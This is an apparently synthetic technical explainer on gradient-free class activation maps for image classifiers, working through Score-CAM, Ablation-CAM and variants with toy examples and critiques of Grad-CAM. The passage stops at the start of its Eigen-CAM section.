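# Gradient-free class activation maps: Score-CAM, Ablation-CAM and Eigen-CAM

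## Class activation maps and the case against gradients

A class activation map (CAM) is a heatmap over a picture that marks the regions an image classifier relied on when it scored the picture for a class such as "tiger cat". People use these maps to check whether a classifier got the label right because of the cat or because of the sofa the cat is lying on. CAM methods take grids of numbers from inside the network, multiply each grid by a weight and add the grids up. They differ mainly in how they choose the weights. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) reviewed 57 papers in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* and found that methods that compute the weights from gradients, especially Grad-CAM, remain the reference point for most of the research. Score-CAM, Ablation-CAM and Eigen-CAM, which all appeared in 2020, use no gradients. The case for them starts from the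 claim that a gradient is a poor measure of how much a feature matters.

### From a picture to a class score

A convolutional neural network receives a picture as a grid of pixel values and passes it through a stack of layers. In a convolutional layer, a filter, which is a small grid of numbers learned in training, slides across the layer's input and produces one number at each position. The number is high where the input resembles the filter's pattern and low elsewhere. The resulting grid is called a feature map, or channel, and a layer has hundreds or thousands of filters, each producing its own map. Usually a ReLU follows, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Filters in early layers respond to edges and corners, and filters in late layers respond to more complex patterns such as parts of objects. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues,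 2015) therefore treats a late feature map as a map of where one visual pattern is present.

The maps get smaller with depth. VGG-16, a 2014 network used in many experiments in this field, takes pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, and its last convolutional layer produces 512 maps of 14 by 14 positions. This layer is usually the target layer, whose maps are used to make the heatmap. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) defend the choice as a compromise, because deeper layers capture more of what is in the picture, but the fully connected layers that follow lose information about where it is.

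The part of the network after the target layer, the head, turns the feature maps into one raw score per class. This raw score is the logit, and it can be any number, positive or negative. A last function, softmax, turns the logits y into probabilities p that add up to 1:

p_c = exp(y_c) / Σ_i exp(y_i)

With two classes and logits of 5 and 3, the probabilities are about 0.88 and 0.12. Logits of 105 and 103 give exactly the same probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

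### The heatmap and its weights

Write A_k for the k-th feature map and w_k for its channel weight for the class in question. The heatmap is

ReLU( Σ_k w_k · A_k )

and software then stretches it to the size of the picture and colours it. Take a toy layer with two feature maps of four positions each. One responds to whiskers and has the values 0, 4, 0 and 2. The other responds to spokes and has the values 3, 0, 0 and 1. If the weights for "cat" are 0.5 and −0.4, the weighted sum at the four positions is −1.2, 2, 0 and 0.6, and ReLU turns the −1.2 into zero. What remains is a hot spot on the whiskers. The original method had no ReLU. Selvaraju and colleagues added it on the ground that negative positions probably belong to other classes. When they took it out again, the error in locating objects on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs in a thousand classes, went from about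 60 to 75 percent.

In the original method, the channel weights 0.5 and −0.4 would be the classifier's own learned class weights. The networks of Zhou and colleagues end in global average pooling, which replaces each feature map by its average, and a single fully connected layer, which multiplies the averages by these weights and adds them up. In the toy layer the averages are 1.5 and 1, so the logit for "cat" is 0.5 × 1.5 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.35. The average of the four heatmap values before ReLU is also 0.35, because both calculations are sums and the order of summing makes no difference. The heatmap before ReLU therefore divides the logit exactly among the positions, apart from a constant bias term, which Zhou and colleagues set to zero.

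CAM breaks down a class score exactly, but only in networks that end in pooling and one fully connected layer. VGG ends in three fully connected layers with ReLUs between them, which mix every position of every feature map, so no single learned number links a given map to a given class. To use CAM on VGG, Zhou and colleagues had to replace those layers with a new convolutional layer, pooling and one fully connected layer, then retrain the network on 1.3 million pictures. The share of pictures whose top-scoring class was wrong rose from 31.2 to 33.4 percent. The resulting heatmaps also described the altered network, not the one the user wanted to understand.

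Grad-CAM made the surgery unnecessary. A gradient is the rate at which an output changes when one input changes a little, and the software that trains networks can compute it through any number of layers. Selvaraju and colleagues take the gradient of the class logit with respect to every position of a feature map and average it over the map's Z positions:

w_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂y_c / ∂A_k(i, j)

Grad-CAM computes the weights of all channels with one forward and one backward pass. On a network that ends in pooling and one layer, the gradient at each position is the class weight divided by Z (0.125 and −0.1 in the toy layer). The Grad-CAM map is then the CAM map times a constant, which normalising the colours removes. On VGG, the weight is a linear approximation to everything between the feature map and the logit, and it holds for small changes to the image.

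### What the critics objected to

A gradient measures how the output responds to a small change in a feature, which may not predict the effect of a large one. The textbook example is the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1 and has the slope σ(z)(1 − σ(z)). If a single feature with the value 10 feeds a sigmoid, the output is 0.99995 and the slope is about 0.00005. Lowering the feature to 9 hardly changes the output, but removing it drops the output to 0.5. The gradient is therefore close to zero even though the score depends entirely on this feature. This is called gradient saturation. *Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang et al., 2020) attributes it to the sigmoid and to the flat half of the ReLU, where the slope is exactly zero.

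Wang and colleagues also call gradients noisy, and Muhammad and Yeasin (2020) write in *Eigen-CAM* that they are "noisy by nature". The evidence for this claim is thinner. Muhammad and Yeasin present it as common knowledge. Wang and colleagues show a map of gradients at single pixels, where neighbouring values vary sharply, but Grad-CAM on VGG-16 averages 196 gradients for each channel, which should remove much of that variation.

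Muhammad and Yeasin add that any method that works backwards from a class score relies on the classifier being right, and gives a distorted map when it is wrong. That seems too strong. A map for a wrong label may look odd and still accurately explain the mistake. The Grad-CAM paper also contains a counterexample, in which Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so that VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999, "boxer" about 10^−20 and "tiger cat" less than 10^−16. The Grad-CAM maps for boxer and tiger cat still highlighted the dog and the cat.

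Wang and colleagues raise their own objection, which they call "false confidence", that a feature map with a larger Grad-CAM weight can contribute less to the class score. They picked feature maps at random, stretched each one to the size of the picture and used it as a mask, so that only the region where the map was high stayed visible. Then they recorded how much the masked picture raised the class score. In their example, three feature maps had Grad-CAM weights of 0.035, 0.027 and 0.021, and the one with the largest weight, which highlighted the head, raised the score least. They suspect this happens because Grad-CAM averages the gradients and because gradients vanish inside the network.

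The example is striking, but it covers only one picture and three channels, and it could have a simpler explanation. A channel adds its weight times its activations to a heatmap. In a network where CAM's decomposition of the logit is exact, a channel with a weight of 0.035 and an average activation of 1 adds 0.035 to the logit, while one with a weight of 0.021 and an average activation of 3 adds 0.063. The second channel matters more despite its lower weight, without any saturation. The masks hide this difference in activation because Wang and colleagues rescale every map to run from 0 to 1 before they apply it. They also judge each channel by the score of the masked picture, which is the same quantity Score-CAM uses to compute its own weights. The example shows that the weights and the masked scores disagree, but not which of them is wrong.

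### The reply from logits

Saturation is the more serious charge, and defenders of Grad-CAM have a ready answer to the sigmoid example: take the gradient of the logit, before any final sigmoid or softmax. The formula of Selvaraju and colleagues does just that. Wang and colleagues, oddly, define Grad-CAM with the gradient of the class probability. They were not alone in this, since Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, also came across Grad-CAM software that uses probabilities. They work out what softmax does to the gradient:

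∂p_c / ∂y_i = p_c (δ_ic − p_i)

where δ_ic is 1 if i and c are the same class and 0 otherwise. When p_c is close to 1 and all the other probabilities are close to 0, every one of these derivatives is close to 0. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, shows it happening. ResNet-18, a newer and smaller network than VGG-16, gave a picture of an axolotl a probability above 1 − 10^−15. The Grad-CAM map from the probability failed to highlight the animal, and the map from the logit highlighted it correctly.

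Even this failure is partly due to limited numerical precision. A single sigmoid at the end of the network multiplies all the channel weights by the same tiny factor, and normalising the colours would cancel that factor if the arithmetic were exact.

Logits have drawbacks too. For a picture of a cat and a dog, Cai found that the logit map for "tiger cat" also highlighted the dog, while the probability map did not. Cai proves that the probability map is a weighted sum of differences between the target class's logit map and those of all the other classes, so features that support cat and dog equally cancel out. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, exploit the fact that probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. They took VGG19, a close relative of VGG-16, summed the activations in the top left corner of its last pooling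 layer, multiplied the sum by ten and added the result to every logit, which left all the probabilities unchanged. The Grad-CAM maps computed from logits moved to the top left corner for every class, while those computed from probabilities stayed where they were.

Advice on whether to use probabilities or logits is mixed. Lerma and Lucas generally prefer probabilities, but say that Grad-CAM may do better with logits because it is prone to vanishing gradients. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), however, found that CAM methods performed better on probabilities.

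Switching to logits removes only the last function in the chain. Nonlinear layers further back can also saturate, which is the argument for Ablation-CAM. Suppose a head with one ReLU unit computes the logit as 5 − 5 · max(0, 1 − a) + 0.1 · b, and a picture gives channel activations a = 2 and b = 1. The logit is 5.1. The gradient for a is zero, because the ReLU unit is off, and the gradient for b is 0.1. Grad-CAM would therefore leave a out of the heatmap, even though setting a to zero lowers the logit by 5 and setting b to zero lowers it by only 0.1. Rescaling the colours cannot repair this, because one channel has saturated and the other has not.

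How much this objection matters depends on the network's head. People used to criticise CAM for requiring pooling followed by one layer, but that is now the standard design. Cai lists ResNet, EfficientNet, MobileNet and even the Swin Transformer as examples. In these networks, if the target layer is directly before the pooling, there is nothing nonlinear between the feature maps and the logit, so nothing there can saturate. The objection still applies to target layers further back and to networks such as VGG-16, which Wang and colleagues used for most of their experiments.

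### Three substitutes and two standards

Score-CAM masks the image with each feature map and computes that map's weight from the class score of the masked image. Ablation-CAM sets one feature map at a time to zero and computes its weight from the drop in the class score. Eigen-CAM projects the feature maps onto their first principal component, the direction in which they vary most, and does not use the class score.

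Whether any of these methods is better than Grad-CAM depends on whether one wants faithfulness or localization. Faithfulness is how well the heatmap shows what the model's output depended on, and localization is how well it covers the object that people marked in the picture. The two differ when a model relies on a shortcut. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a VGG-16 classifier to tell doctors from nurses on pictures from an image search, in which 78 percent of the doctors were men and 93 percent of the nurses were women. The Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. Maps that covered the white coat and the stethoscope would have looked more sensible but been less faithful. When the researchers balanced the training pictures, accuracy on new pictures rose from 82 to 90 percent, which is some evidence that the original model had relied on faces, as the maps indicated.

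In the same paper, the two standards rank Grad-CAM and CAM differently. To test faithfulness, Selvaraju and colleagues covered a picture patch by patch, noted how the score changed, and correlated the changes with the heatmap. Grad-CAM reached a rank correlation of 0.254 and CAM reached 0.208, neither of them high on a scale where 1 is full agreement. To test localization, they drew a box around the hottest region and compared it with a box drawn by people. CAM had the lower error when the five top-scoring classes were allowed, at 45.1 percent against 46.4 percent for Grad-CAM.

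Cai argues that work on CAM methods often confuses the two qualities, and offers a way to tell them apart. The test uses a picture of a cat and a dog and requests a heatmap for "yellow lady's slipper", an orchid, which is the class with the lowest predicted probability. Some popular relatives of Grad-CAM, including LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, tend to mark the animals anyway.

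## How Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM weight each channel

Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM weight each channel using class scores instead of gradients. To get these scores, they run the network again after changing either the input image (Score-CAM) or the network itself (Ablation-CAM).

### Score-CAM step by step

In Score-CAM, Wang and colleagues measure what one part of an input contributes by copying that part into an empty baseline input, such as a blank picture, and seeing how far the class score rises. They call this rise the Increase of Confidence. For each channel, the feature map determines which part of the picture to copy.

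For a picture X, a class c and a channel k, the method first enlarges the feature map A_k to the size of the picture, using interpolation to fill in the values between. It then rescales the enlarged map so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1:

H_k = (Up(A_k) − min Up(A_k)) / (max Up(A_k) − min Up(A_k))

The result serves as a mask. Score-CAM multiplies the picture by it, pixel by pixel (written ∘), runs the whole network on the masked picture and subtracts the score of the baseline picture X_b:

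S_k = f_c(X ∘ H_k) − f_c(X_b)

Once every channel has its S_k, a softmax turns them into weights that add up to 1:

w_k = exp(S_k) / Σ_j exp(S_j)

Score-CAM applies the softmax across the channels of the target layer, instead of across the classes as a classifier does. The heatmap is then ReLU( Σ_k w_k · A_k ), as in Grad-CAM. The sum uses the original feature maps, and the rescaled ones serve only as masks.

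The mask fades pixels instead of cutting them out, because Wang and colleagues thought an all-or-nothing mask was a poor choice when the interest is in a region rather than a single pixel. The colour that pixels fade to depends on how the images are preprocessed. For VGG-16, the software subtracts the average ImageNet colour from every pixel before masking, so a pixel with a mask value of 0 becomes average grey, not black. A pixel with a red value of 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.415 above the average of 0.485. A mask value of 0.25 keeps a quarter of that difference, which lowers the red value to about 0.59.

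An older method, RISE, also scores masked pictures, but it draws its masks at random. Wang and colleagues point out that Score-CAM needs no procedure for making masks, because each feature map already marks where its filter responded. The map marks these places only roughly. Enlarging a VGG-16 map treats each of its 196 values as if it depended only on the 16 by 16 pixel block beneath it, but in a deep layer each value depends on a much wider area. The mask can therefore fade pixels that helped activate the channel.

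The rescaling also discards how strongly the channel responded. In the toy layer of four positions, the whisker map's values of 0, 4, 0 and 2 become 0, 1, 0 and 0.5. A barely active channel with the values 0, 0.04, 0 and 0.02 produces the same mask, so it gets the same score and weight. The difference in strength affects only the final sum, where the faint map adds a hundredth as much heat. For a channel with the same value everywhere, such as one that did not respond at all, the formula divides zero by zero, so software has to treat that case separately.

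### What the softmax does to the weights

Wang and colleagues define Score-CAM with a formula in which the weight is S_k itself, with no softmax. They add the softmax in their step-by-step algorithm, and explain in a comment that it makes the weights add up to 1. Dividing each score by the sum of the scores would also do this, but would give quite different results.

Suppose the toy layer has a third feature map, for fur, and the three masked pictures get "cat" scores of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.05. We will ignore the baseline for now.

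| Feature map | Values | Masked score | Weight by softmax | Weight by dividing by the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whiskers | 0, 4, 0, 2 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Fur | 0, 2, 2, 0 | 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Spokes | 3, 0, 0, 1 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.04 |

The whisker picture scores sixteen times as high as the spoke picture, but after the softmax its channel has only about twice the weight. This changes the heatmap. The four positions get 0.68, 2.51, 0.58 and 1.19 with the softmax weights, and 0.13, 3.30, 0.52 and 1.43 with the other weights. The first position, which only the spoke channel responds to, has 27 percent of the peak heat with the softmax weights and 4 percent with the other weights. The softmax weights also make it hotter than the third position, where there is fur.

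The softmax gives the same weights whether the baseline is grey, black or a blurred copy of the picture. Subtracting the same number from every score divides every exponential by the same factor, which cancels. If Wang and colleagues had divided by the sum instead, the choice of baseline would have mattered. A baseline score of 0.04 would then change the weights in the example to 0.74, 0.25 and 0.01.

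Because the baseline cancels in the softmax over channels, two open-source libraries of CAM methods compute the same Score-CAM weights even though they handle the baseline differently. TorchCAM includes the baseline in its documented formula, but its code subtracts the score of the full, unmasked image instead, while the Score-CAM code in pytorch-grad-cam subtracts nothing.

More seriously, no channel can count against a class, because the exponentials in the softmax are always positive and so every channel gets a positive weight. In the first toy example, CAM gave the spoke map a weight of −0.4 for "cat", and the final ReLU then cleared the spokes from the heatmap. In Score-CAM the same map can only add heat. If the feature maps themselves come out of a ReLU, the weighted sum has no negative values, and the final ReLU in the Score-CAM formula does nothing. The definition without the softmax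 allows a negative weight when the masked picture scores below the baseline.

The softmax also limits how far the weights can spread. If the scores are probabilities, they differ by at most 1, so no weight can be more than e (about 2.7) times another. In a layer of 512 channels, if one masked picture gets a probability of 1 and the other 511 get 0, the first picture's channel receives a weight of 0.0053 and each of the others receives 0.0019. Those 511 channels together still hold 99.5 percent of the total weight, so the heatmap is close to a plain average of all the feature maps.

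Score-CAM's weights are even closer to equal when the target class is absent from the picture. For the class "orchid" and the photograph of a cat and a dog, every masked picture will have an orchid probability near zero. If none exceeds 0.01, no weight is more than about 1 percent larger than any other. The heatmap then shows where the layer as a whole is active, which is probably on the animals. It cannot be blank, because the weights are positive and add up to 1.

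### Logits or probabilities

The Score-CAM paper doesn't make clear whether the scores are probabilities. The algorithm defines the score as the logit of class c, but in the text Wang and colleagues prefer the value after the classifier's own softmax. They reason that each run of the network is independent and the scale of raw scores isn't fixed between runs, so a relative score is a better measure.

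The Score-CAM paper supports the choice of probabilities over logits with a photograph of a dog and a cat that the network classifies as a dog. For "boxer", the map highlights the dog with either kind of score. For "tiger cat", the map made with logits highlights both animals, while the one made with probabilities separates them, even though the network gives the cat a lower probability than the dog. In another photograph, VGG-16 gave "bull mastiff" 49.6 percent and "tiger cat" 0.2 percent, and Score-CAM still highlighted the right animal for each class.

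This is hard to reconcile with the algorithm. Suppose a mask that shows only the cat raises the probability of "tiger cat" to 0.9, and a mask that shows only the dog leaves it at 0. A softmax over channels gives the cat channel e^0.9 ≈ 2.5 times the weight of the dog channel. If the two are equally active, the dog still appears in the map at 41 percent of the cat's strength. If the probabilities themselves are the weights, as in the definition, the dog channel has zero weight and adds nothing to the map.

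Logits behave the opposite way. Suppose the logit for "tiger cat" is 9 when only the cat shows and 6 when only the dog shows, which is plausible because dogs and cats share many features. If these logits are used directly as weights, the dog gets two thirds of the cat's weight, so the map marks both animals. After a softmax over channels, the cat's weight is e^3, or about 20, times the dog's, and the dog nearly disappears from the map. The published comparison therefore fits the definition, in which the scores are the weights, better than it fits the algorithm. The logits and probabilities here are invented, so this is only an inference about how Wang and colleagues made the pictures.

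With logits, the factor-of-e limit no longer applies, and the weights can become too uneven. Masked logits of 12, 9 and 4 give softmax weights of about 0.952, 0.047 and 0.0003, so one channel supplies nearly the whole heatmap. How uneven the weights get depends on the scale of the network's logits. Doubling all the logits would raise the ratio between the first two weights from about 20 to about 400 without changing the order of the channels.

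Score-CAM produces an almost even average of the feature maps when it uses probabilities, and a map dominated by a few channels when it uses logits. People who use the software will usually get the logit version. TorchCAM's documentation says it uses the score before softmax, although a comment in its code still refers to softmax probabilities. The pytorch-grad-cam implementation uses whichever value the user selects from the model's output, and standard ImageNet classifiers output logits. However, *Poly-CAM* (Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer, 2022) describes the Score-CAM weight as a probability. Two experiments with "Score-CAM" may therefore have tested rather different methods.

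### Ablation-CAM step by step

Desai and Ramaswamy (2020), in *Ablation-CAM*, present their method as a response to the criticism of gradients. Ablation means removing a part of a system to find out what the part did. Here the part is a channel. The method runs the network once on the unaltered picture and stores the feature maps and the logit y of the class. It then sets every position of one feature map to zero, leaves all the other maps as they were, and runs the head on the result. This gives a new logit, y_k. After restoring the channel it goes on to the next one. The weight is the fraction of the logit that disappeared with the channel:

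w_k = (y − y_k) / y

If the logit is 10 and falls to 8 without the channel, the weight is 0.2. If it rises to 11, the channel was lowering the logit and the weight is −0.1. The heatmap formula is the usual one, and its ReLU has an effect here because negative weights can make the weighted sum negative.

The formula starts from a slope. Treat the logit as a function of one feature map, and compare its value when the map is present with its value when the map is all zeros. The change in the logit divided by the distance between these two points is

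slope_k = (y − y_k) / ‖A_k‖

where the norm ‖A_k‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared values in the map. Grad-CAM uses the slope at the point where the feature map actually is. This formula gives the average slope over the whole way from absent to present, which is why saturation at the end point does not set it to zero.

In the earlier example of a head with one ReLU unit, channel a had an activation of 2 and a gradient of zero, even though removing it lowered the logit by 5, from 5.1 to 0.1. Its slope is 5/2 = 2.5, and its Ablation-CAM weight is 5/5.1, about 0.98. Channel b has a slope of 0.1, equal to its gradient, and a weight of about 0.02. Ablation-CAM therefore ranks the two channels by their actual effect on the logit.

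In their weight, Desai and Ramaswamy divide by y instead of the norm. A norm taken over 196 positions is usually large compared with the change in y that one of 512 channels can make, so the slopes are very small numbers, whereas a fraction of the logit is easy to read. Small numbers alone would not spoil a heatmap, because normalising the colours removes any factor that all the channels share. But the norm differs from channel to channel, so replacing it with y changes the map.

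Suppose removing either of two channels lowers the logit by 1, and their maps have norms of 10 and 2. If the weights were slopes, meaning the drop divided by the norm, they would be 0.1 and 0.5, and the two weighted maps would be equally strong. The published weights are equal for both channels, so the first weighted map is five times as strong as the second. A channel's strength therefore counts twice, once in the drop it causes and again when the weight multiplies the map.

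Using the logit for y keeps softmax saturation from affecting the weights, as it does in Grad-CAM. Suppose two classes have logits of 12 and 2, and removing a channel lowers the first to 7. That logit falls by 42 percent, but the class's probability falls by less than 1 percent. Using probabilities would also give hardly any weight to a fur channel that supports "cat" and "dog" equally, for the same reason that such features cancel out in Grad-CAM maps made from probabilities.

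Unlike probabilities, logits can be negative, and a negative y reverses the sign of every weight. Suppose y is −2 and falls to −3 when a channel is removed. The channel supported the class, but its weight is (−2 + 3)/(−2) = −0.5. The ReLU then removes the regions that support the class and keeps those that count against it.

The two-channel toy layer, where the logit for "cat" was 0.35, shows how easily this can happen. Removing the whisker channel would lower the logit to −0.4, and removing the spoke channel would raise it to 0.75. The Ablation-CAM weights are therefore about 2.14 and −1.14, and the heatmap marks the whiskers. Subtracting 1 from the logits of all classes leaves the probabilities and predictions unchanged, but the "cat" logit y becomes −0.65. The weights are then about −1.15 and 0.62, and the heatmap for "cat" marks only the spokes.

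Dividing by y has little benefit to justify this risk. When y is positive, it divides every weight by the same number, and scaling the heatmap for display cancels that factor. Using y − y_k alone, or dividing by the absolute value of y, would give the same heatmap for positive logits and the correct one for negative logits. In practice, the winning class usually has a logit well above zero, so the risk is mainly in heatmaps for classes that the network scores low.

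### Showing a region or removing a channel

Score-CAM weights a channel by how well the network recognises the class when given only the image region where that channel is active. Ablation-CAM instead uses how much the class score falls when that channel alone is removed.

Score-CAM weights a channel by how well the region it highlights supports the class, rather than by the channel's own effect on the class score. The masked picture goes through the whole network, so all the channels respond to it again. Suppose a channel responds to the colour pink, is active on a cat's nose and mouth, and has no influence on any class score. Its mask shows the middle of the cat's face, so the masked picture scores well for "cat" and the channel gets a high weight. Ablation-CAM gives the same channel a weight of zero, because removing it does not change the logit. Score-CAM's heat still falls on a part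 of the picture that the network can use.

Ablation-CAM has trouble with redundant channels. Suppose the head computes a logit as 5 − 5 · max(0, 1 − a − b), and the image gives a = 1 and b = 1. The logit is 5, and it stays at 5 if either channel is removed alone. Both channels therefore get a weight of zero and the heatmap is blank, although removing both would reduce the logit to 0. Keeping one channel and removing the other, in the spirit of Score-CAM, would show that either is sufficient.

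Englebert and colleagues deal with a similar tension on the side of the picture. They argue that an important region should raise the score when it is shown and also lower it when it is hidden. Alongside the Score-CAM weight they define one that turns the mask around:

w⁻_k = ReLU( f_c(X) − f_c(X ∘ (1 − H_k)) )

The network receives the image with the channel's region faded out, and the weight is the resulting drop in probability. The ReLU discards regions whose removal raises the score. The third weight combines this test with the one that keeps only the channel's region, as ReLU( f_c(X) + f_c(X ∘ H_k) − f_c(X ∘ (1 − H_k)) ), with the baseline score set to zero.

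The two tests can give very different weights. Suppose the full picture has a probability of 0.9 for "cat". If the face alone gets 0.8 and the picture without the face gets 0.85, the face is sufficient but hardly necessary, perhaps because the body is just as recognisable. Its weight is 0.8 by the first test and 0.05 by the second. If another region gets only 0.1 on its own, but the picture without it falls to 0.3, its weights are 0.1 and 0.6. The combined weight, which is the sum of the two, is 0.85 for the face and 0.70 for the other region. Both regions now have a high weight, but the reader can no longer tell which test each one passed.

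Hiding a region is closer to Ablation-CAM than showing it is. However, hiding removes the pixels from every channel that uses them, while Ablation-CAM removes one channel and leaves the others that respond to the same pixels. In the example of the two interchangeable channels, if both are active on the whiskers, hiding the whiskers switches off both and the score falls as it should.

### Masked pictures as unfamiliar inputs

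Score-CAM masks an image so that one patch is clear and the rest fades into grey. Classifiers learn from ordinary photographs, so the score for a masked image may depend as much on the grey as on the patch. When the score falls, the mask may have removed something the network needed or produced a picture the network handles badly, and Score-CAM provides no way to distinguish the two.

Englebert and colleagues raise this objection against the insertion and deletion tests, which add or remove pixels step by step and are likely to produce pictures unlike natural ones. They fill in the missing parts with a blurred copy of the picture, partly to avoid sharp artificial edges that could disrupt the prediction, but they do not think this removes the problem. The same reasoning applies to the masked pictures that Score-CAM uses to compute its weights, although its masks have the advantage of soft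 edges because they are enlarged from a 14 by 14 map by interpolation.

The softmax over channels cancels any part of the grey's effect that is the same for every mask, just as it cancels the baseline. If the grey lowered every masked logit by 2, for example, the weights would not change. But masks differ a good deal in how much of the picture they let through, so the grey affects some logits more than others, and Score-CAM tends to favour broad feature maps over narrow ones. A channel that is active almost everywhere yields a masked picture close to the original, which scores well whatever the channel responds to, while a channel that is active in one small spot yields a nearly uniform grey picture, even if that spot is decisive.

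Rescaling feature maps to the range from 0 to 1 can add to the problem. A map whose values all lie between 1.00 and 1.01 contains almost no information about location. Rescaling stretches its tiny variations into a mask with completely clear and completely grey areas, and the network then scores an image masked by this more or less accidental pattern. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* lists sensitivity to mask design among the recurring weaknesses of gradient-free methods, along with their heavy computation. Eshghi and colleagues also note there that the choice of rescaling alone can substantially change the measured faithfulness.

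Ablation-CAM avoids artificial images, but zeroing a channel still gives the head artificial activations. After a ReLU, a channel is normally zero when its feature is absent, so zeros are common in training. However, the whisker channel may never have been zero in training while every other cat channel was active. The problem is worse in layers without a ReLU, because zero may lie in the middle of a channel's normal range, where it doesn't indicate that a feature is absent.

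The *ablation layer* code of pytorch-grad-cam departs from Desai and Ramaswamy for this reason. If the lowest activation in the layer is exactly 0, it sets the channel to 0. Otherwise it sets the channel to the lowest activation minus ten million. This avoids using an ordinary value, but no head has received anything like it in training, so the resulting drop in the logit may be a poor measure of the channel's contribution. The code also looks up the lowest activation again after each channel, in a batch that already contains the altered values. Each channel in the batch therefore gets a value ten million lower than the one before, and its weight can depend on its position in the batch.

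### Attempts to repair the masks

Wang, Naidu and colleagues (2020), in *SS-CAM*, tried to make Score-CAM less noisy. In their example, a photograph of a bull mastiff, the Score-CAM map spreads well beyond the dog, and they suspect that the ReLU is responsible. They borrow the remedy from SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to a picture many times and averages the resulting gradient maps. SS-CAM averages scores instead. For each channel, it makes N noisy versions of the masked picture, runs the network on all of them and uses the mean score as the weight.

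SS-CAM has two versions. One adds the noise to the feature map before multiplying the map with the picture, which makes the mask grainy. The other multiplies first and adds the noise to the masked picture. The averaging should make the weight depend less on accidental details of a single mask, such as the pattern that rescaling amplifies in a nearly constant map.

The noise is surprisingly large, however. Wang, Naidu and colleagues use a standard deviation of 2, with 35 noisy copies for their example pictures and 10 for most of their measurements. TorchCAM uses the same standard deviation by default and adds the noise to a mask that runs from 0 to 1, so the standard deviation is twice the mask's full range. Where the mask is 0 and should hide the picture, half of the pixels get a positive multiplier and half a negative one. Where the mask is 1 and should leave the picture clear, about 31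 percent of the multipliers are still negative. A negative multiplier makes a brighter-than-average pixel darker than average. As a result, the hidden areas reappear as speckle and the clear areas break up.

In the other version, noise with a standard deviation of 2 is also strong, since white and black lie only about 2 to 2.6 units from the average colour after the usual normalisation. Smoothing therefore makes the weight steadier but takes the inputs further from ordinary photographs. The results in the SS-CAM paper do not show a clear gain. In a test on 2,000 pictures, the heatmaps from the two versions of SS-CAM preserved the class score better than Score-CAM's 49.8 and 47.8 percent of the time.

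TorchCAM also contains IS-CAM, a variant from the same year that averages over masked images of different strengths. The multipliers in the code are running sums of tenths, so with the default of ten steps they go 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 1.0, 1.5 and so on up to 5.5, rather than stopping at full contrast (1.0) as one might expect. Six of the ten images have more contrast than the masked original, and most of those have pixel values outside the range of any real photograph.

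In *Reliable or Deceptive?*, Mitra, Sukul and colleagues (2024) omit the noise and change the rescaling. Their method, ScoreCAM++, was presented at a conference workshop a year later in a paper of the same name (*ScoreCAM++*, 2025). They argue that stretching a feature map to the range from 0 to 1 does not separate its important regions clearly enough from its unimportant ones, so they apply the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, to every value instead. This function leaves small numbers almost unchanged and brings large ones close to 1: tanh(0.04) is 0.04, tanh(1) is 0.76 and tanh(4) is 0.999.

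The main effect, which Mitra and colleagues do not emphasise, is that the mask now depends on how strongly the channel responded. The original rescaling had the defect of giving the faint whisker map, with values of 0, 0.04, 0 and 0.02, the same mask as the strong one. Now the faint map's mask lets through at most 4 percent of the contrast, so the masked picture is almost plain grey and scores hardly higher than the baseline.

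Greater contrast between important and unimportant regions is a less certain benefit of tanh. The strong whisker map has values of 4 and 2 at its two active positions. The original rescaling turns these into mask values of 1 and 0.5, while tanh turns them into 0.999 and 0.964, so the less active position goes from half faded to almost fully visible. Tanh increases the contrast between activations well below 1 and those well above it, but flattens the differences among the high ones. Its effect therefore depends on the typical size of the target layer's activations, which varies between networks. A nearly constant map around 1.00 now lets the whole picture through at about three quarters of its contrast, and probably scores well for any class in the picture.

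Mitra and colleagues also value tanh because it preserves negative activations, which they take as signs of what the network disregards. But a mask value of −1 shows a region at full strength, with its brightness and colours reversed around the average, instead of hiding it. This never happens with feature maps from a ReLU, but it could happen in a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of patches and has activations of both signs. Mitra and colleagues tested their method on a vision transformer.

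Their weight formula subtracts the full image's score instead of a baseline's, and it has no softmax over channels. Taken literally, it would give a channel a negative weight whenever masking lowers the score, and the final ReLU would leave many heatmaps largely blank. The softmax in the Score-CAM algorithm avoids this problem because it cancels the subtracted score.

ScoreCAM++ also applies tanh to the feature maps in the final sum, so the heatmap becomes ReLU( Σ_k w_k · tanh(A_k) ). No channel can then add more than its own weight at any position, however active it is. In the original sum, a channel with an activation of 40 and a small weight could contribute more than a channel with an activation of 2 and a larger weight.

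To separate the two changes, Mitra and colleagues tested VGG-19 on ImageNet with tanh in the masks only and with tanh in both the masks and the maps in the sum. They measured Average Drop, the mean percentage by which the class score falls when the heatmap masks the picture, where lower is better. Average Drop was 9.76 percent with tanh in the masks only and 4.28 percent with tanh in both places, and the version with both changes also did better on about 80 percent of the individual pictures. The channel weights were the same in both versions, so changing the maps in the sum removed more than half of the drop that remained after the first change. It is unclear whether the new masks alone improve on the old ones, because these figures can't be compared with the paper's main results. There, the complete method has an Average Drop of 7.28 percent rather than 4.28 on the same network and dataset,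 and Score-CAM has 12.75 percent.

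## How Eigen-CAM makes a map without a class

Unlike Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM, Eigen-CAM needs only one forward pass and ignores the class scores. It takes the feature maps of the target layer and finds the pattern that accounts for the most activity in them. Muhammad and Yeasin assume that training preserves the relevant features of a picture and smooths out the rest. If so, the strongest pattern in the last convolutional layer should lie on the main object.

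### The main pattern in a layer

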